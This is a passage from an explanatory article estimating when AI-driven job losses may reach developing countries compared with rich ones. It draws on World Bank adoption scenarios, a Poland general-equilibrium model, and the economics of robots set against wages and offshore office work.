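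The projection also assumes that firms will create the office jobs. If the "white-collar bypass" that Gmyrek and colleagues warn about prevented this, exposure would stay closer to 25% than 30%.

### Will poorer countries catch up in using AI?

The World Bank's baseline for AI adoption follows an S-curve, roughly as the internet did, in which use grows slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. It projects that use will reach 95% of people in high-income countries and 75% in developing countries by 2055. The gap widens from 24 percentage points now to 46 in 2035 because rich countries go through the steep part of the curve first.

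By 2055 the baseline gap is 20 points, slightly smaller than today's. Much of the widening therefore reflects a delay, so job losses in developing countries would come later but would not necessarily be much smaller. However, the eventual narrowing is an assumption, because the World Bank chose the end points.

In a faster scenario, both groups reach 95% by 2055. Use in developing countries rises to nearly 20 times its present level by 2035, compared with a little over ten times in the baseline. Rapid technical progress would only quadruple their exposure. The World Bank concludes that the pace of adoption will matter more than that of technical progress.

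Much of this contrast comes from the World Bank's very low starting point for AI use. Use can grow 20-fold only if fewer than 5% of people use AI at the start. The World Bank relied on ChatGPT traffic data, which leave out other chatbots. Microsoft's broader estimate for the Global South was 16.2% in the second quarter of 2026. If use rose in a straight line from that level to 95% in 2055, it would reach about 41% in 2035, or 2.5 times the present level. By that measure, rapid technical progress would matter more than rapid adoption.

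Few firms in developing countries use AI agents yet, so the World Bank could still be right about uses of AI that replace workers, but the comparison of 20 with four doesn't show that it is.

A rough calculation of how long the delay might be assumes that employers everywhere cut 10% of the exposed work for which they use AI. It uses Microsoft's figures as a proxy for adoption in exposed jobs.

- Rich countries now: 33% exposure × 28.8% adoption × 10% = a gross loss of about 1% of jobs.
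- Developing countries now: 16% × 16.2% × 10% = about 0.3%.
- Developing countries in 2035, with moderate technical progress: 25% × 41% × 10% = about 1%.

On these assumptions, developing countries would take about nine years to reach the loss that rich countries would have today. The 10% figure is made up, so only the delay matters, and it would be shorter if exposed workers in developing countries use AI much more than other people there do.

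### Poland and the importance of changing jobs

Neither set of scenarios allows for people who lose one job and find another. The World Bank has tried to include them in a computable general equilibrium model of Poland, which it classifies as high-income. This type of model is a set of equations for a whole economy in which prices and wages adjust until supply matches demand in every market. The Poland model runs year by year, so investment in one year affects what firms can produce in the next.

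Most such models treat a new technology as a simple rise in productivity, but this one splits production into two bundles. "Hardware" combines physical labour with machines and buildings, and "software" combines people's mental work with AI. AI can replace mental work, while it makes hardware more useful. For example, a bank can replace an analyst with AI, but a builder becomes more valuable when AI plans the site well. Gmyrek explains in *How to measure the economy-wide impact of AI* that the model uses the ILO's exposure index. This lets the scope for replacing people differ between industries, according to a UN description of a session on the framework.

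The World Bank's *AI could boost Poland's economy by up to 12% by 2035* (2026) estimates that AI could raise Poland's GDP by between 1.3% and 12.1% by 2035, depending on how quickly firms invest and workers adapt. Business services, a large employer in Poland, would be among the first industries affected. About 8% of Polish firms used AI in 2025, compared with 20% across the EU.

The job figures vary even more. *World Bank*, the Polish broadcaster TVP World's article about the research, gives a shortfall of only 3,000 jobs by 2035 if workers and new entrants can move easily between industries, and 341,000, or about 2% of employment, if they can't. Even with easy movement, employment in finance and insurance is 24.8% lower than it would have been without AI, while construction gains workers.

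Suppose AI removes 100 jobs in banks and insurers, and the money it saves pays for 97 new jobs elsewhere, many of them in construction. If everyone can switch, three people are left without work. If only 40 can, the same job losses leave 60 people out of work while employers struggle to fill 57 posts.

That difference matters for comparing countries, because two countries with identical exposure and adoption could have very different net job losses. The researchers chose how easily workers move between occupations in the model, and the two job figures come from different settings. The results therefore aren't evidence of how easily a 50-year-old insurance clerk in Warsaw can become an electrician. The actual outcome could fall between the two figures, or outside that range if AI improves faster than the researchers assumed.

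The model also allows AI to replace only mental work, so the results don't cover robots that do the builder's job too, a possibility that matters a great deal for poorer countries. *The MANAGE-WB Applied General Equilibrium Model of the World Bank*, by Beyene, Britz and colleagues, documents the underlying model, which covers a single country that trades with the rest of the world. It can't show whether Poland would lose jobs before Germany. Gmyrek notes that more than 50 countries use the World Bank's model, so researchers could run the AI version for countries such as Poland, Kenya and the Philippines with the same assumptions about technology. That would test which countries lose jobs first much better than anything available now.

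### A forecast of more jobs

Euronews' *Światowe Forum Ekonomiczne* (2026) reported in December that the World Economic Forum expects 89 million more jobs worldwide by 2032 despite AI. This total doesn't show which countries would lose jobs first. It is also compatible with large losses from AI, because jobs can grow for many other reasons, including population growth. The increase is small compared with the number of new workers, since about 16 million people enter South Asia's labour market each year, or 96 million over six years.

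Other projections cover economic growth instead of jobs. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) projects that AI will raise growth in the near term mainly through investment, especially in advanced economies. If so, some of the earliest new jobs would be in the same countries as the earliest losses and would offset part of those losses.

### What would bring poorer countries' losses forward?

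The World Bank's exposure scenarios count jobs that become exposed for the first time. They leave out already exposed jobs in which software goes from being able to do some of the tasks to being able to do most of them, a change that AI agents make more likely. The share of jobs at risk of automation is now about three times as high in high-income countries as in developing ones. If all the jobs in which AI would now mostly help the worker also became at risk, the share would be only 1.6 times as high.

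Better AI agents could remove much of the protection that poorer countries get from having fewer clerks, even without any advance in robotics. Slow adoption has limited this effect so far, since American firms are more than twice as likely to use agents as firms in the six developing countries. Firms in those countries are also less sure what to expect. On average, they thought that, with the same number of staff, AI would raise their output over three years by 2% if it developed slowly and by 21% if it developed quickly. American firms expected 3% and 8%.

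Robots, however, have to be bought, so they are more likely to replace workers where wages are high. If a robot that can do one labourer's work costs $15,000 a year to own and run, it would save money for an employer who pays $40,000 a year but lose money for one who pays $2,000. The two labourers are equally exposed, but only the better-paid one is likely to lose the job. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in American and Chinese cities, while motorcycle-taxi drivers in Kampala face no comparable threat. So if AI spreads to manual work, exposure could rise fastest in poor countries while job losses still come first in rich ones.

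Many manual workers in poor countries are also self-employed, so they have no employer to replace them. Farmers with their own plots are more likely to use AI for advice than to lose their work to it. In the Indian state of Odisha, an advisory service that added AI after its launch now reaches more than 7 million farmers. A randomised evaluation found that the service improved harvests and reduced severe crop losses, but it didn't separate the effect of AI from that of ordinary advice. Higher yields could eventually mean that fewer people need to farm, but that change would be slow and, in many countries, welcome.

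Poorer countries are more vulnerable to job losses in industries that export to richer ones. If robots made shirts in Ohio more cheaply than people do in Dhaka, Bangladeshi garment workers could lose their jobs even if Bangladesh had no robots. The World Bank expects AI to shift trade in favour of countries with plenty of capital, which is consistent with this risk. The technology for automating call centres is much further along than shirt-making robots, and workers there could lose their jobs if foreign clients decided to use it.

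A shortage of computing power wouldn't prevent AI from displacing workers in developing economies. These economies have less than a quarter of the world's data-centre capacity, and the 24 poorest have less than a tenth of 1%, according to Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026). That may make it harder for their firms to build AI products. But a clerk in Nairobi can use a chatbot that runs in Ireland, and an American bank can automate customer service work done in the Philippines without a data centre there.

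Poorer countries could most easily lose jobs early in office work done for foreign customers, because those losses would require only better AI agents and customers willing to use them. Large early losses among farmers and builders would require robots cheap enough to compete with some of the lowest wages in the world.
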